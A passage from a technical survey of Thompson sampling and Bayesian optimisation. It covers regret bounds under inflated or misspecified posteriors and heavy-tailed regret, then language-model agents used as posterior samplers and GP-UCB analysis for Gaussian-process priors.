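The learner's prior is wrong in this example. In the other example the prior can be right, but the learner assumes a noise variance of 1 when the rewards have no noise. It measures two coefficients once each, then measures one of them again, usually the larger. The prior pulls estimates towards zero, and the second measurement undoes part of this pull, so the sum of the two estimates is too high by 0.054 on average.

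Such a small bias matters only in very high dimensions. If there are 10,000 such pairs and an action's reward is minus one hundredth of the sum of all coefficients, the learner underestimates that reward by 5.4 on average, or about six posterior standard deviations. If the only other action gives zero reward and no information, the learner can again get stuck.

### When the uninflated method is enough

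Both failures need an action that gives no information. In *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025) rule out such failures by assuming that the set of actions surrounds the origin and has a smooth, curved boundary, as a ball does. They prove that Thompson sampling without inflation then has regret of order d√T · log T in every world. This was the first proof that it can reach the optimal dependence on d in a non-trivial linear problem.

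The circle shows why curvature helps. If the learner's drawn coefficients point a small angle φ away from the true direction, so does its action. The learner loses about φ²/2 times the length of θ, and its information about the perpendicular direction grows by an amount of order φ². A draw that underestimates the best reward is as informative as one that overestimates it, but earlier proofs did not use the information from underestimates.

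Abeille and colleagues' bound also contains a ratio that measures how unevenly the boundary curves. For the set of points where |x_1|^q + … + |x_d|^q is below a constant, the ratio is 1 for a ball (q = 2) and q − 1 for larger q. As q grows, the set approaches a cube and the bound becomes useless, so it gives no useful guarantee for cubes or other sets with corners.

On a cube, inflation increases regret. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, describe inflation as counting each observation as only a fraction α of one. With α = 1/d, which multiplies the posterior variance by about d, they prove an upper bound on regret of order d^(3/2)√T · log T for a broad class of priors and reward distributions. They also prove a lower bound for the inflated method that matches this up to the logarithm.

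In the hard problem, each component of the action lies between −1 and 1, and each coefficient is either √(d/T) or −√(d/T). The best action matches the sign of every coefficient. With d = 25 and T = 10,000, the coefficients are ±0.05. Even in the last round, the inflated draws have a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the learner gets each sign wrong about 16% of the time if its estimates are accurate. Each wrong sign adds 0.1 to the regret per round, and over d coefficients and T rounds the total regret is of order d^(3/2)√T. With the uninflated standard deviation of 0.01, wrong signs would be rare by the last round.

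Hamidi and Bayati show that a much smaller inflation factor suffices if the best action varies randomly from round to round and the posterior's uncertainty does not differ greatly between directions. Their modified method checks the second condition in each round and uses the full factor only when that condition fails. In simulations with 50 coefficients and 100 random actions per round, its regret was much closer to the uninflated method's than to the fully inflated method's.

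Another approach is to make every draw optimistic. *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations* (Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári, 2026) replaces the random error that a draw adds to each action's estimated reward with its absolute value, scaled to equal the UCB bonus on average. The learner needs only two linear optimisations per round, one for the draw and one for its mirror image. The proof is nearly as simple as UCB's, but the bound is still of order d^(3/2)√T. The average equals the UCB bonus for a fixed action, but the learner chooses its action after seeing the draw and so favours actions with large errors. Taking the maximum over many draws brings the method closer to UCB, although the paper gives no regret bound for a finite number of draws.

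### Runs with very high regret

Fixed-world regret is an average over runs. The loss in a single run is Σ_a Δ(a) · N_T(a), where N_T(a) is the actual count for action a in that run. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) study methods that attain the Lai–Robbins constant, including KL-UCB and Thompson sampling. They show that, for normal rewards, the probability of a loss above x is roughly 1/x, for x from any small power of T up to a constant times T. The ratio of the logarithms of this probability and 1/x tends to 1, so the two may differ by constant and logarithmic factors.

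Thompson sampling does well in most runs. For two actions with a gap of 0.1, noise of variance 1 and T = 10,000, Fan and Glynn's asymptotic formulas for typical runs give a loss of 184 with a standard deviation of 86. But rare bad runs dominate the higher moments, so the average squared loss grows at least about as fast as T, although the average loss grows only like log T.

The bad runs begin with bad luck on the best action. Suppose B is the better action, but its first rewards average only m, which is below the mean of A. A method tuned to the Lai–Robbins constant takes an action that seems to have mean m only about n = (log T)/D(m, μ(A)) times in T rounds. The chance that n rewards from B average m is about exp(−n · D(m, μ(B))), so the chance that the learner abandons B for the whole game is about

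T^(−D(m, μ(B)) / D(m, μ(A))).

The table shows the calculation for the example with a gap of 0.1.

| B's average falls below A's mean by | Tries of B before the learner abandons it | Chance of such bad luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,840 | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| 0.5 | 74 | 1 in 580,000 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 in 69,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 in 26,000 |

A disastrous run is most likely to come from a few terrible rewards rather than many mediocre ones. As m falls further, the ratio of the two divergences approaches 1 and the probability of such a run approaches 1/T. The opposite mistake, overestimating A for the whole game, requires a number of lucky rewards proportional to T, and its probability falls exponentially with T.

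Regret has lighter tails with coins because a coin can do no worse than fail every time. For coins with success probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, the worst start is for B, the better coin, to fail on about its first 13 tosses, which has probability 0.4¹³, or 1 in 150,000. The probability that KL-UCB's regret exceeds x then falls like x^(−1.32). The exponent approaches −1 as the two success probabilities get closer.

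### Slight misspecification and the cost of a lighter tail

A tail of 1/x is barely light enough for the average regret to be logarithmic, so even a small error in the noise model can break that guarantee. Suppose the learner assumes a noise variance of σ² but the true variance σ₀² is larger. Unlucky samples are then more common than the learner allows for. Fan and Glynn show that the tail becomes heavier, x^(−σ²/σ₀²), both for KL-UCB and for Thompson sampling with normal priors.

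If the true variance is 10% higher than the learner assumes, the average regret grows at least about as fast as T^0.09, and if it is twice as high, at least about as fast as √T. Positive correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect on KL-UCB, even if the learner assumes the correct variance.

The remedy is again to exaggerate the uncertainty. If the learner assumes 1 + b times the true noise variance, the tail of the regret distribution falls as x^(−(1+b)), but the learner takes inferior actions about 1 + b times as often. The upper bound in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) likewise grows almost in proportion to the variance multiplier.

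No method can do this while taking inferior actions less often on average. Fan and Glynn prove that if, in every world, the probability that an inferior action takes up any fixed share of the rounds falls at least as fast as T^(−(1+b)), then the learner must take each inferior action at least (1 + b) · (log T)/D times on average, for large T.

In the example with a gap of 0.1, setting b = 1 doubles the typical loss from 184 to 368 but reduces the chance of a near-total loss from roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. If the noise model is right and only the average loss matters, this trade is not worthwhile, since a loss of 1,000 with a chance of 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.1 to the average. The case for b = 1 is stronger when a single run matters or when the noise variance is uncertain. With b = 1, the true variance can be up to twice the learner's original estimate before the tail becomes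 heavier than 1/x.

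## What happens when the prior or the posterior is wrong?

Every Bayesian bound on Thompson sampling relies on the sampled action and the best action having the same distribution given the history. This holds only if the learner samples from the correct posterior, which it does not do if it starts from the wrong prior or can compute the posterior only approximately.

The confidence-bound proof shows where the mismatch enters. If U_t(a) is the upper bound of action a, the expected loss in a round now has three parts:

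E[μ(A_best) − μ(A_t)] = E[μ(A_best) − U_t(A_best)] + E[U_t(A_best) − U_t(A_t)] + E[U_t(A_t) − μ(A_t)].

The middle term is zero when the posterior is correct. In the earlier example, the upper bounds of coins A and B were 0.80 and 0.75, and the learner believed that A was better with probability 3.5%. If the correct probability is 50%, the upper bound averages 0.775 for the better coin and 0.752 for the coin the learner tosses, so the middle term adds 0.023. The proof does not guarantee that this term shrinks. The information-ratio proof fails at its first step, which uses the same probabilities for the learner's choice and for the best action.

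### A true world with a prior probability of 1%

Suppose coin A gives a reward with known probability 0.5, and coin B gives one with probability either 0.6 or 0.4. The true value for B is 0.6, but the learner's prior gives that value a probability of only 1%. Thompson sampling therefore tosses B with probability 1% at first. Tosses of A provide no information about B, so this probability stays at 1% until the first toss of B, which comes after 99 tosses of A on average.

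The odds against the true world start at 99 to 1. Each toss of B divides them by 1.5 if it pays and multiplies them by 1.5 if it fails. At the average rate of evidence, it takes about 57 tosses to bring the odds down to even, and unlucky runs take much longer. The odds fall in most runs, but their average over all runs stays at 99 to 1 however often the learner tosses B, because 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1.

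Bayes' rule also relates the two worlds exactly. The expected number of tosses of A when B is better equals the initial odds, 99, times the expected number of tosses of B when B is worse. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner tosses B about 32 times on average if B is worse, so it tosses A about 3,200 times on average if B is better. The table gives approximate regrets at T = 10,000, calculated by treating the odds as a continuous random process.

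| Prior probability that B is better | Regret if B is better | Regret if B is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 9 |
| 10% | 55 | 6 |
| 1% | 320 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 910 | 0.9 |

A confident prior reduces regret by at most 9 when it is right and can increase it by several hundred when it is wrong. With the 1% prior, the learner still favours A after 10,000 rounds in about one run in ten.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analysed problems with two actions and two possible worlds. They proved upper and lower bounds showing that, if the true world has prior probability p, the worst-case regret is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1−p)T) when p is close to 1. Ignoring constants, at T = 10,000 this is 1,000 for p = 1% and 10 for p = 99%. Their lower bound for small p uses a problem in which the two actions' mean rewards differ by 1/√(8pT), which is 0.035 for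 p = 1% at the same T.

The upper bound for small p uses the fact that 1/p_t stays the same on average, where p_t is the posterior probability of the true world.

1. Because of this, the probability that p_t ever falls from p to a lower value b is at most b/p. A learner that reaches b might lose the gap Δ in every remaining round, which adds at most ΔTb/p to the expected regret.
2. While p_t stays above b, the learner tries the informative action often enough for p_t to reach 1.5p after a number of rounds of order 1/(bΔ²) on average. This adds regret of order 1/(bΔ).
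3. Choosing b = √(p/T)/Δ makes both contributions of order √(T/p).
4. The same argument then applies from 1.5p, where √(T/p) is smaller by a factor of 1.22. The contributions form a geometric series, so their sum is of the same order.

It is not known whether √(T/p) is still an upper bound when there are more than two worlds. The prior probability of the exact truth can also be misleading. A uniform prior over a fine grid of coin probabilities gives each world a tiny probability, yet Thompson sampling can have low regret in all of them because the worlds share structure.

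### A prior that is slightly wrong

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare two Thompson samplers in worlds drawn from the true prior. One uses that prior and the other uses a wrong one. Let ε be the total variation distance between the priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the means of two actions never differ by more than B, the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

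2T²εB.

1. Given the same record, the two learners' action probabilities differ by at most the distance between their posteriors.
2. Some records push the posteriors far apart, but such records are rare. Averaged over records, the distance is at most 2ε in every round.
3. Over T rounds, the distributions of the two learners' records are therefore at most 2Tε apart.
4. Once the records differ, the learners' total rewards can differ by up to TB.

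The bound grows with the square of the horizon T because a longer game gives the learners more chances to diverge and increases the reward lost when they do. Suppose the correct prior gives one of two coins a 50% chance of being better and the learner uses 51%. Then ε = 0.01, B = 0.1 and the bound is 0.002T², which is 0.2 for ten rounds. Beyond 50 rounds the bound exceeds 0.1T, the most a learner could lose in T rounds.

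Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is about T²ε/2 when there are far more actions than rounds and ε is far below 1/T, so the T² factor cannot be removed in general. The bound is therefore most useful for short tasks, such as choosing the few articles a news site can recommend before a visitor leaves.

Such a site has many visitors and can estimate the prior from earlier ones. For coins with independent Beta priors, on the order of K² log K/ε² tasks are enough to estimate the prior to within ε with high probability, even if each task lasts only two rounds. In simulations with six correlated actions and ten rounds per task, a learner that estimated the prior's means and correlations from 5,000 tasks did about as well as one that knew the prior. A learner that estimated only the means levelled off at a much lower reward.

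### Constant errors in the posterior

For complex models, the learner usually must approximate the posterior, for instance by fitting a simpler distribution to it. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, show that an arbitrarily small error can lead to linear regret if it never shrinks. What can go wrong depends on whether the error is measured by KL(P‖S) or KL(S‖P), where P is the correct posterior and S is the distribution the learner samples from.

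The learner can explore too much even when D(P, S) is small. Suppose there are two actions, and S multiplies P's probability that the better one is best by exp(−ε) and moves the removed probability to worlds in which the other action is better. Then D(P, S) is at most ε, but the learner takes the worse action with probability at least 1 − exp(−ε) in every round. With ε = 0.01 and a gap of 0.1, this adds about 10 to the regret over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million. Extra exploration doesn't help, because P may already put nearly all its probability on the best action, and the error comes from sampling from S.

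The learner can explore too little even when D(S, P) is small. In the example with a 1% prior on the truth, suppose S contains only the world in which A is better. Then D(S, P) = log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. The learner always tosses A and learns nothing about B, so the posterior never changes. D(S, P) stays at about 0.01 nats, and the regret is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds.

Forced exploration fixes this second kind of failure. In round t, the learner takes a random action with probability q_t and otherwise samples from S. The probabilities q_t must tend to zero, but their sum must grow without limit, as with q_t = 1/t.

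1. The learner takes every action infinitely often, so the correct posterior probability z of an inferior action being best tends to zero.
2. If S gives that action probability s, then D(S, P) is at least s · log(1/z) − log 2.
3. If D(S, P) never exceeds ε, then s is at most (ε + log 2)/log(1/z), which also tends to zero.

With q_t = 1/t, the learner makes only about ten forced choices in 10,000 rounds. Regret is then sublinear even if ε is large, although the theorem gives no rate. Progress may be slow, since the bound on s in Step 3 is still 19% when ε = 2 and z = 10⁻⁶.

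Phan and colleagues simulated a problem with 50 correlated actions over 3,000 rounds, averaging over 1,000 runs. One learner used a posterior that ignored the correlations, and another replaced the posterior with an ensemble of five models. Forced exploration lowered the regret of both. In a separate two-action simulation, forced exploration did not help a learner whose sampling distribution was 4.5 times too wide.

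### Langevin sampling

An approximation whose error shrinks as data arrive can preserve the regret bound. Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) show in *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* how fast the error may have to shrink. In their example, the learner draws from the correct posterior, except that after n tries of the inferior action, it has probability n^(−α) of replacing that action's draw with a high fixed value. The regret is then at least of order T^(1−α). This lower bound is √T for α = 1/2 and falls to log T only for α = 1.

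Langevin sampling draws from a posterior by a noisy climb. Starting from some parameter value θ, the learner repeats

θ ← θ + h · (slope of the log posterior at θ) + √(2h) · Z,

where h is a small step size and Z is fresh standard normal noise. The slope pulls θ towards values that fit the data and the prior, and the noise spreads it around them. After enough steps, θ is approximately a posterior draw.

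Mazumdar and colleagues prove that a constant number of steps per round, each using a constant number of past observations, gives regret of order log T, the same as with exact draws. Each round starts from the previous round's final θ, and the step size falls like 1/n. Starting afresh each round would require a number of steps that grows like log n. The error only has to be as small as the posterior's own width, about 1/√n, but they measure it by how far probability has to move to turn the approximate distribution into the posterior. That measure rules out the example above, in which a little probability sits far from where it belongs.

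Their theorem requires the log-likelihood to be strongly concave in the parameters, so that it has a single peak. The theorem therefore doesn't cover neural networks, whose posteriors generally have many peaks. They also widen the posterior, for the same reason that proofs for linear rewards widen it.

More computation can also improve how regret depends on the dimension d. *Tight Regret and Complexity Bounds for Thompson Sampling via Langevin Monte Carlo* (Huix, Zhang and Durmus, 2023) uses Tong Zhang's "feel-good" version of Thompson sampling, which gives extra weight to worlds with a high best reward. For linear rewards, its regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms, instead of d^(3/2)√T. The paper's regret bound includes the sum of the sampling errors over all rounds, multiplied by a factor of order √T, so each draw has to be very accurate. Plain Langevin sampling needs on the order of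 dT⁴ data evaluations, while a version that accepts or rejects each step to correct its bias needs on the order of dT². With d = 10, T = 10,000 and constants ignored, these are 10¹⁷ and 10⁹ evaluations.

### A prior on the best action alone

Another approach is to specify less by placing a prior only on which action is best, as Wang (2026) does in *MINTS*. *A Minimalist Bayesian Framework for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) sets out the same construction.

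1. For each action, find the world that fits the data best among all worlds in which that action is best.
2. Multiply the likelihood of the data in that world by the action's prior probability.
3. Scale these numbers so that they add up to one, and draw an action with the resulting probabilities.

In the same example, A paid off in 50 of 100 tosses and B in 240 of 400. The best fit in which A is at least as good as B gives both coins a pay-off probability of 0.58, and the data are about 5.1 times less likely under it than under the unrestricted fit. With equal prior weights, the learner tosses A with probability 1/6.1, or 16%. Thompson sampling tosses A with probability only 3.5%, because it averages over all worlds in which A is better, and most of them fit the data less well than the best one does.

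This extra exploration does not change the long-run rate. For normal rewards, Wang proves that the regret in almost every run approaches the Lai–Robbins formula. If the method assumes slightly more noise than there is, its expected regret is also at most of order √(KT log K) at every horizon.

To use knowledge about the shape of the problem, the learner only has to exclude impossible worlds in step 1. Wang tests this on twelve actions whose mean rewards rise to a single peak and then fall. The standard formula gives 593 at T = 20,000. A learner that knows the shape eventually has to explore only the two neighbours of the best action, which reduces the figure to 165. Over 100 runs, the version of MINTS that used the shape stayed close to the lower figure and had fewer very bad runs than three specialised methods. Without knowledge of the shape, Thompson sampling did better than MINTS, which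 did slightly better than UCB.

MINTS still needs a likelihood for the rewards. It also has to solve an optimisation problem for each action, so it suits problems with few actions and complicated constraints.

### Language models as the posterior

Posterior sampling is harder when no convenient formula describes the unknown world. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, note that attempts to do it with neural networks had given mixed results on problems that are hard to explore, or had stayed within small domains. They use three language models instead. One keeps a written summary of what the learner knows and how uncertain it is, one writes a plausible hypothesis from that summary, and one acts as if the hypothesis were true.

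Arumugam and Griffiths first tested this with GPT-4o on five coins over 100 rounds, where one coin gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with 0.4. The result depended on the temperature of the hypothesis-writing model, a setting that controls how random its output is. At 1.2, the learner had lower average regret over 20 runs than exact Thompson sampling with uniform priors. At 1 or below, it often behaved greedily, and they expect linear regret over longer horizons. This resembles the under-exploration that Phan and colleagues describe, because the hypotheses vary too little.

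A second test shows the effect of a wrong prior. The learner had 20 rounds to solve a customer's technical problem, and in each round it could ask a question or suggest a fix. GPT-4o supplied the prior as a list of possible causes with probabilities. The list sometimes omitted the real cause, and no evidence could then add it. With this prior, the learner did about as well as other language-model agents. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure that the real cause was on the list, but still let GPT-4o choose its probability, the learner did far better than the others.

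The method also outperformed three other agent designs at Wordle and at finding a three-digit code among 720 possibilities in eight attempts. In a three-state navigation task with random moves, its regret was linear with GPT-4o, but with o1-mini it was similar to that of exact posterior sampling. Its planning failed again on a larger version of the task. These experiments used 20 to 40 runs and short horizons, and most used models from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how regret grows in the long run.

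Every regret bound that covers these learners assumes that their samples are good enough. *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (2023) proves a Bayesian regret bound for language-model agents by assuming a mechanism that samples from the posterior. It suggests approximating this mechanism by giving the model random resamples of the past data. Whether a particular language model comes close enough has to be tested, and Phan and colleagues' examples show that even a small error can be too much if it persists.

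## How much regret do Bayesian optimisation methods incur?

An engineer who tunes a robot's gait chooses among a continuum of settings, and each trial is expensive. The linear model carries information from one action to another, but few real rewards depend on the action in a straight line. Bayesian optimisation uses a more flexible prior, under which the mean reward is a random smooth function f over a d-dimensional region. In round t the learner picks a point x_t and observes f(x_t) plus normal noise of variance σ². Its total loss over T rounds is

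R_T = Σ_t [f(x_best) − f(x_t)],

where x_best is the point at which f is highest. The best point evaluated is then within R_T/T of the maximum. Most results in this field limit R_T in a single run and hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of f and the noise. The average of R_T over all runs is the Bayesian regret. The bounds below assume that the prior is correct.

### Gaussian processes

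The usual prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The prior mean is normally zero, and a kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). Two kernels dominate the theory. With r for the distance between x and x′ and ℓ for a length scale, the squared exponential kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)).

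The Matérn kernel has an extra parameter ν for smoothness. With u = √(2ν) · r/ℓ, it is

k(x, x′) = (2^(1−ν)/Γ(ν)) · u^ν · B_ν(u),

where Γ is the gamma function and B_ν a modified Bessel function. For ν = 2.5 this simplifies to (1 + u + u²/3) · exp(−u). At ν = 0.5 the functions are continuous but too jagged to have a slope. They become smoother as ν rises, and in the limit the kernel becomes the squared exponential.

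Suppose the learner has evaluated n points. Let y be the list of its observations, K the n × n matrix of covariances between the function values at those points, and c(x) the list of covariances between f(x) and those values. The posterior is again a Gaussian process, with mean and variance

m(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

s²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c(x).

The mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The variance depends on where the learner has evaluated f but not on what it observed there.

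For example, the kernel could be squared exponential with length scale 0.2 on the interval from 0 to 1, with noise variance 0.025. If the learner evaluates f at 0 and observes 1, then m(x) = k(x, 0)/1.025 and s²(x) = 1 − k(x, 0)²/1.025. The last column of the table gives the upper bound m(x) + 4.71 · s(x). The next part explains the multiplier 4.71.

| Point | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Upper bound |
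|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 1.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 3.17 |
| 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 4.19 |
| 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 4.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.71 |

### The GP-UCB method and its proof

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved the first sublinear regret bounds for functions of this kind. Their method, GP-UCB, evaluates the point with the highest value of

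m(x) + √β_t · s(x).

If the learner chooses among N points, β_t = 2 log(N t² π²/(6δ)). With 1,000 points and δ = 0.1, √β_t is 4.71 in the second round, so the learner in the table moves to 0.36. The uncertainty there is close to its maximum, and the good first result at 0 still raises the mean a little.

The proof assumes that k(x, x) is at most 1 and has five steps.

1. Given the record, f(x) is normal with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x). It therefore lies more than √β_t · s(x) from its mean with probability at most exp(−β_t/2). Over all N points this adds up to at most 6δ/(π²t²), and over all rounds to at most δ. With probability 1 − δ, every confidence bound holds in every round.
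2. While the bounds hold, the upper bound of the chosen point is at least that of x_best, which is at least f(x_best). The true value of the chosen point is at most 2√β_t · s(x_t) below its upper bound. The loss in round t is therefore at most 2√β_t · s(x_t).
3. The observation in round t has variance s²(x_t) + σ² given the record, and variance σ² once f is known. It therefore provides ½ log(1 + s²(x_t)/σ²) nats of information about f. The sum over T rounds is at most γ_T, the maximum information gain, defined as the most that any T evaluations can reveal about f.
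4. Since s²(x_t) is at most 1, it is at most log(1 + s²(x_t)/σ²)/log(1 + 1/σ²). The sum of s²(x_t) over all rounds is therefore at most 2γ_T/log(1 + 1/σ²).
5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the widths s(x_t) add up to at most √T times the square root of that sum. Together with step 2 this gives

   R_T ≤ √(8 T β_T γ_T / log(1 + 1/σ²)).

Steps 3 to 5 generalise the elliptical potential argument for linear rewards, replacing d times a logarithm with γ_T. Setting δ near 1/T turns the result into a bound on Bayesian regret, because the rare failures then add little to the average regret.

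A continuous region has infinitely many points, so the union bound in step 1 fails. In their proof, Srinivas and colleagues instead place a grid over the region and make it finer in each round. If the slopes of f are bounded, which is very likely for smooth kernels, the value of f at the grid point nearest x_best is at most 1/t² below the maximum. These errors add at most π²/6 to the regret in total, and β_t now grows like d log t. The argument covers the squared exponential kernel and Matérn kernels with ν above 2, but not the popular choices ν = 0.5 and ν = 1.5.

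The theorem's constants are so large that its limit on regret can exceed the regret from choosing points at random. Srinivas and colleagues simulated the setting in the table with 1,000 points and 1,000 rounds. Spreading the rounds over five evenly spaced points would give about 22 nats of information, so γ_T is at least 22 and the theorem's limit is nearly 1,500. Choosing points at random would lose at most about 1,300 on average. The method did much better in the simulation. It matched other standard rules, and it improved when they divided β_t by five.

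They also tested GP-UCB on records from 46 temperature sensors in an office and 357 traffic sensors on a Californian highway, estimating the kernel from two thirds of each data set. Again it did about as well as the best competing rule. These tests ran for as many rounds as there were sensors, so they show good early performance but give no evidence about how fast regret grows.

### How fast the maximum information gain grows

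For a set of T points with covariance matrix K, the information gain is ½ log det(I + K/σ²), and γ_T is the largest value over all such sets. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but each extra evaluation adds less information the more points the learner has already evaluated. A greedy rule that always evaluates the point with the largest posterior variance therefore collects at least 1 − 1/e (63%) of the maximum. The posterior variance doesn't depend on the observed values, so the learner can compute the greedy choices before the first experiment and multiply their information gain by about 1.58 to get an upper bound on γ_T.

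For K unrelated actions with prior variance 1, γ_T is about (K/2) · log(1 + T/(Kσ²)), and the GP-UCB bound is of order √(KT) up to logarithmic factors. For smooth functions, the growth of γ_T depends on how the kernel divides the variance of f among independent components, ordered from coarse to fine. The learner can gain roughly ½ log(1 + Tλ/σ²) nats of information about a component with variance λ, which is close to zero when λ is far below σ²/T. Under the squared exponential kernel, the variances fall so fast that only about (log T)^d components contribute much information. Under a Matérn kernel, they fall as a power of the component's rank, and about T^(d/(2ν+d)) components do.

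| Prior | Growth of γ_T | Regret bound for GP-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in d coefficients | d log T | d√T |
| Squared exponential | (log T)^(d+1) | √T · (log T)^((d+2)/2) |
| Matérn with smoothness ν | T^(d/(2ν+d)) | T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) |

The first and last regret bounds omit logarithmic factors. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 in two dimensions, γ_T grows like T^(2/7) and the regret bound like T^0.64. The weaker limit on γ_T from Srinivas and colleagues would give T^0.77. Vakili and colleagues published the better exponent in 2021, but their proof assumed a property of the components that nobody had established in general. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) proves the same exponent without that assumption, but with a slightly larger logarithmic factor, by comparing the region with the surface of a sphere in one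 more dimension.

### Why GP-UCB learns less than the maximum

In step 3 the proof replaces the information the learner actually collects with the most it could collect. A learner that seeks the maximum of f does not try to collect as much as possible. Suppose it evaluated only x_best, T times. All entries of K would then be 1, and a T × T matrix of ones has a single non-zero eigenvalue, T. The information gain would be

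½ log(1 + T/σ²),

which grows only like log T for every kernel. In the simulated setting above this is 5.3 nats after 1,000 rounds, compared with about 22 from five spread-out points. Iwazaki ran GP-UCB for 200 rounds on a one-dimensional function drawn with ν = 2.5. Its choices clustered at the maximum, and after about 30 rounds its information grew much as this formula describes.

To turn this into a proof, Iwazaki uses two properties that a random smooth function has with high probability. Its highest peak exceeds every other local peak by some positive margin, and near that peak f is below its maximum by at least a constant times the squared distance from x_best. A point with a small loss must therefore lie close to x_best. Here is the argument for ν = 2.5 in two dimensions, leaving out constants and logarithms.

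1. The old bound limits the average loss per round to T^(−0.357). At most half of the rounds can have more than twice the average loss.
2. In the other half, the learner's points lie within about √(T^(−0.357)) = T^(−0.179) of x_best.
3. In a disc of radius ρ, the maximum information gain is only about ρ^(10/7) · T^(2/7). For this radius it is T^0.03.
4. Repeating the proof of GP-UCB for these rounds gives a regret of T^0.515 instead of T^0.64.
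5. The rounds with larger losses are at most half as many, and the same steps apply to them, then to the worse half of those, and so on. The contributions shrink geometrically.

The exponent falls all the way to 0.5 if 2ν + d is at most ν². In two dimensions this requires ν of at least 2.73, so ν = 2.5 just misses. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, remove this condition by using the clustering more than once. Their starting point is a limit on how many rounds, n, can have a loss of Δ or more. By steps 2 to 4 of the GP-UCB proof, the squared losses in those rounds add up to at most a constant times β_T · γ_n, since data from the other rounds can only reduce the posterior variance. Each squared loss is at least Δ², so

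n · Δ² ≤ constant · β_T · γ_n.

Because γ_n grows more slowly than n, this caps n. For ν = 2.5 in two dimensions, the calculation needs three groups of rounds.

| Loss in the round | Distance from the maximum | Number of rounds, at most | Total regret, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above T^(−0.28) | Any | T^0.78 | √T |
| From T^(−0.43) to T^(−0.28) | T^(−0.14) | T^0.93 | √T |
| Below T^(−0.43) | T^(−0.22) | T | √T |

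The large losses are too few to matter, and the points with small losses lie so close together that observing them provides little information. Each group therefore adds regret of order √T up to logarithms. Other kernels may need more groups, but the number is finite exactly when ν is above 2. Lowering the exponent from 0.64 to 0.5 reduces the power of T from 373 to 100 at T = 10,000, and from about 7,200 to 1,000 at a million rounds. For the squared exponential kernel, the bound becomes √T · log T in every dimension. In two dimensions, this reduces the logarithmic factor at T = 10,000 from (log T)² = 85 to log T = 9.2.

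These comparisons cover only growth in T. The constants depend on δ, the noise, the length scale, ν, the size of the region, the dimension and the particular function drawn. If the function's two highest peaks are almost equal, or its top is very flat, the learner needs many more rounds before its choices cluster and the better rate applies. Nobody has worked out how often the Gaussian process produces such functions. The √T rate therefore holds with any fixed probability below 1 but does not yet give a bound on the Bayesian regret, which averages over all draws, including these. Iwazaki also points out that if d grows even as slowly as log T, the constants can make the bound grow faster than T.

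Jonathan Scarlett had already achieved √(T log T) regret in one dimension in 2018, using a method that eliminates unpromising regions. His method requires the margin between the peaks and the curvature at the maximum in advance. GP-UCB requires neither, since they appear only in the proof of its regret bound.

### Thompson sampling and lenient regret

Thompson sampling draws a whole function from the posterior and evaluates the point where that function is highest. Users don't have to choose β_t, for which the theoretical value is too cautious and a smaller value has no guarantee. Drawing a whole function exactly is impossible in a continuous region, so software uses approximations, and the regret proofs don't account for the approximation error.

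The method's Bayesian regret is of order √(T · γ_T), up to logarithms, because the sampled point and the true maximiser have the same distribution given the data so far. Takeno and Iwazaki extend the improved analysis to this method. They prove that, with any fixed probability below 1, its regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, for the squared exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with ν above 2.

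They also bound the lenient regret of Thompson sampling, a measure that Nadav Merlis and Shie Mannor introduced in 2021. Lenient regret counts only losses of at least Δ, which suits a user who is content to be within Δ of the maximum. For any fixed Δ, the expected lenient regret of Thompson sampling grows only like a power of log T. Most of its total regret over a long run therefore comes from points that are nearly as good as the best.

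The tolerance Δ matters more for rougher functions. Under the squared exponential kernel, the upper bound on the expected number of rounds with a loss of Δ or more is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ multiplies the bound by four. Under the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 in two dimensions, the bound grows like 1/Δ^2.8, so halving Δ multiplies it by about seven. Earlier work had shown that GP-UCB has polylogarithmic lenient regret with high probability, but had not shown this in expectation.

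### The rare disasters of Thompson sampling

GP-UCB's regret bound depends very weakly on the failure probability. In the simulated setting, lowering δ from 10% to 1% raises √β_T, and therefore the bound, by about 5%. For Thompson sampling, a bound on the average gives only a crude guarantee through Markov's inequality, in which the limit on regret is proportional to 1/δ. By bounding the average of R_T², Takeno and Iwazaki improve this to

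R_T = O(√(T γ_T log T / δ))

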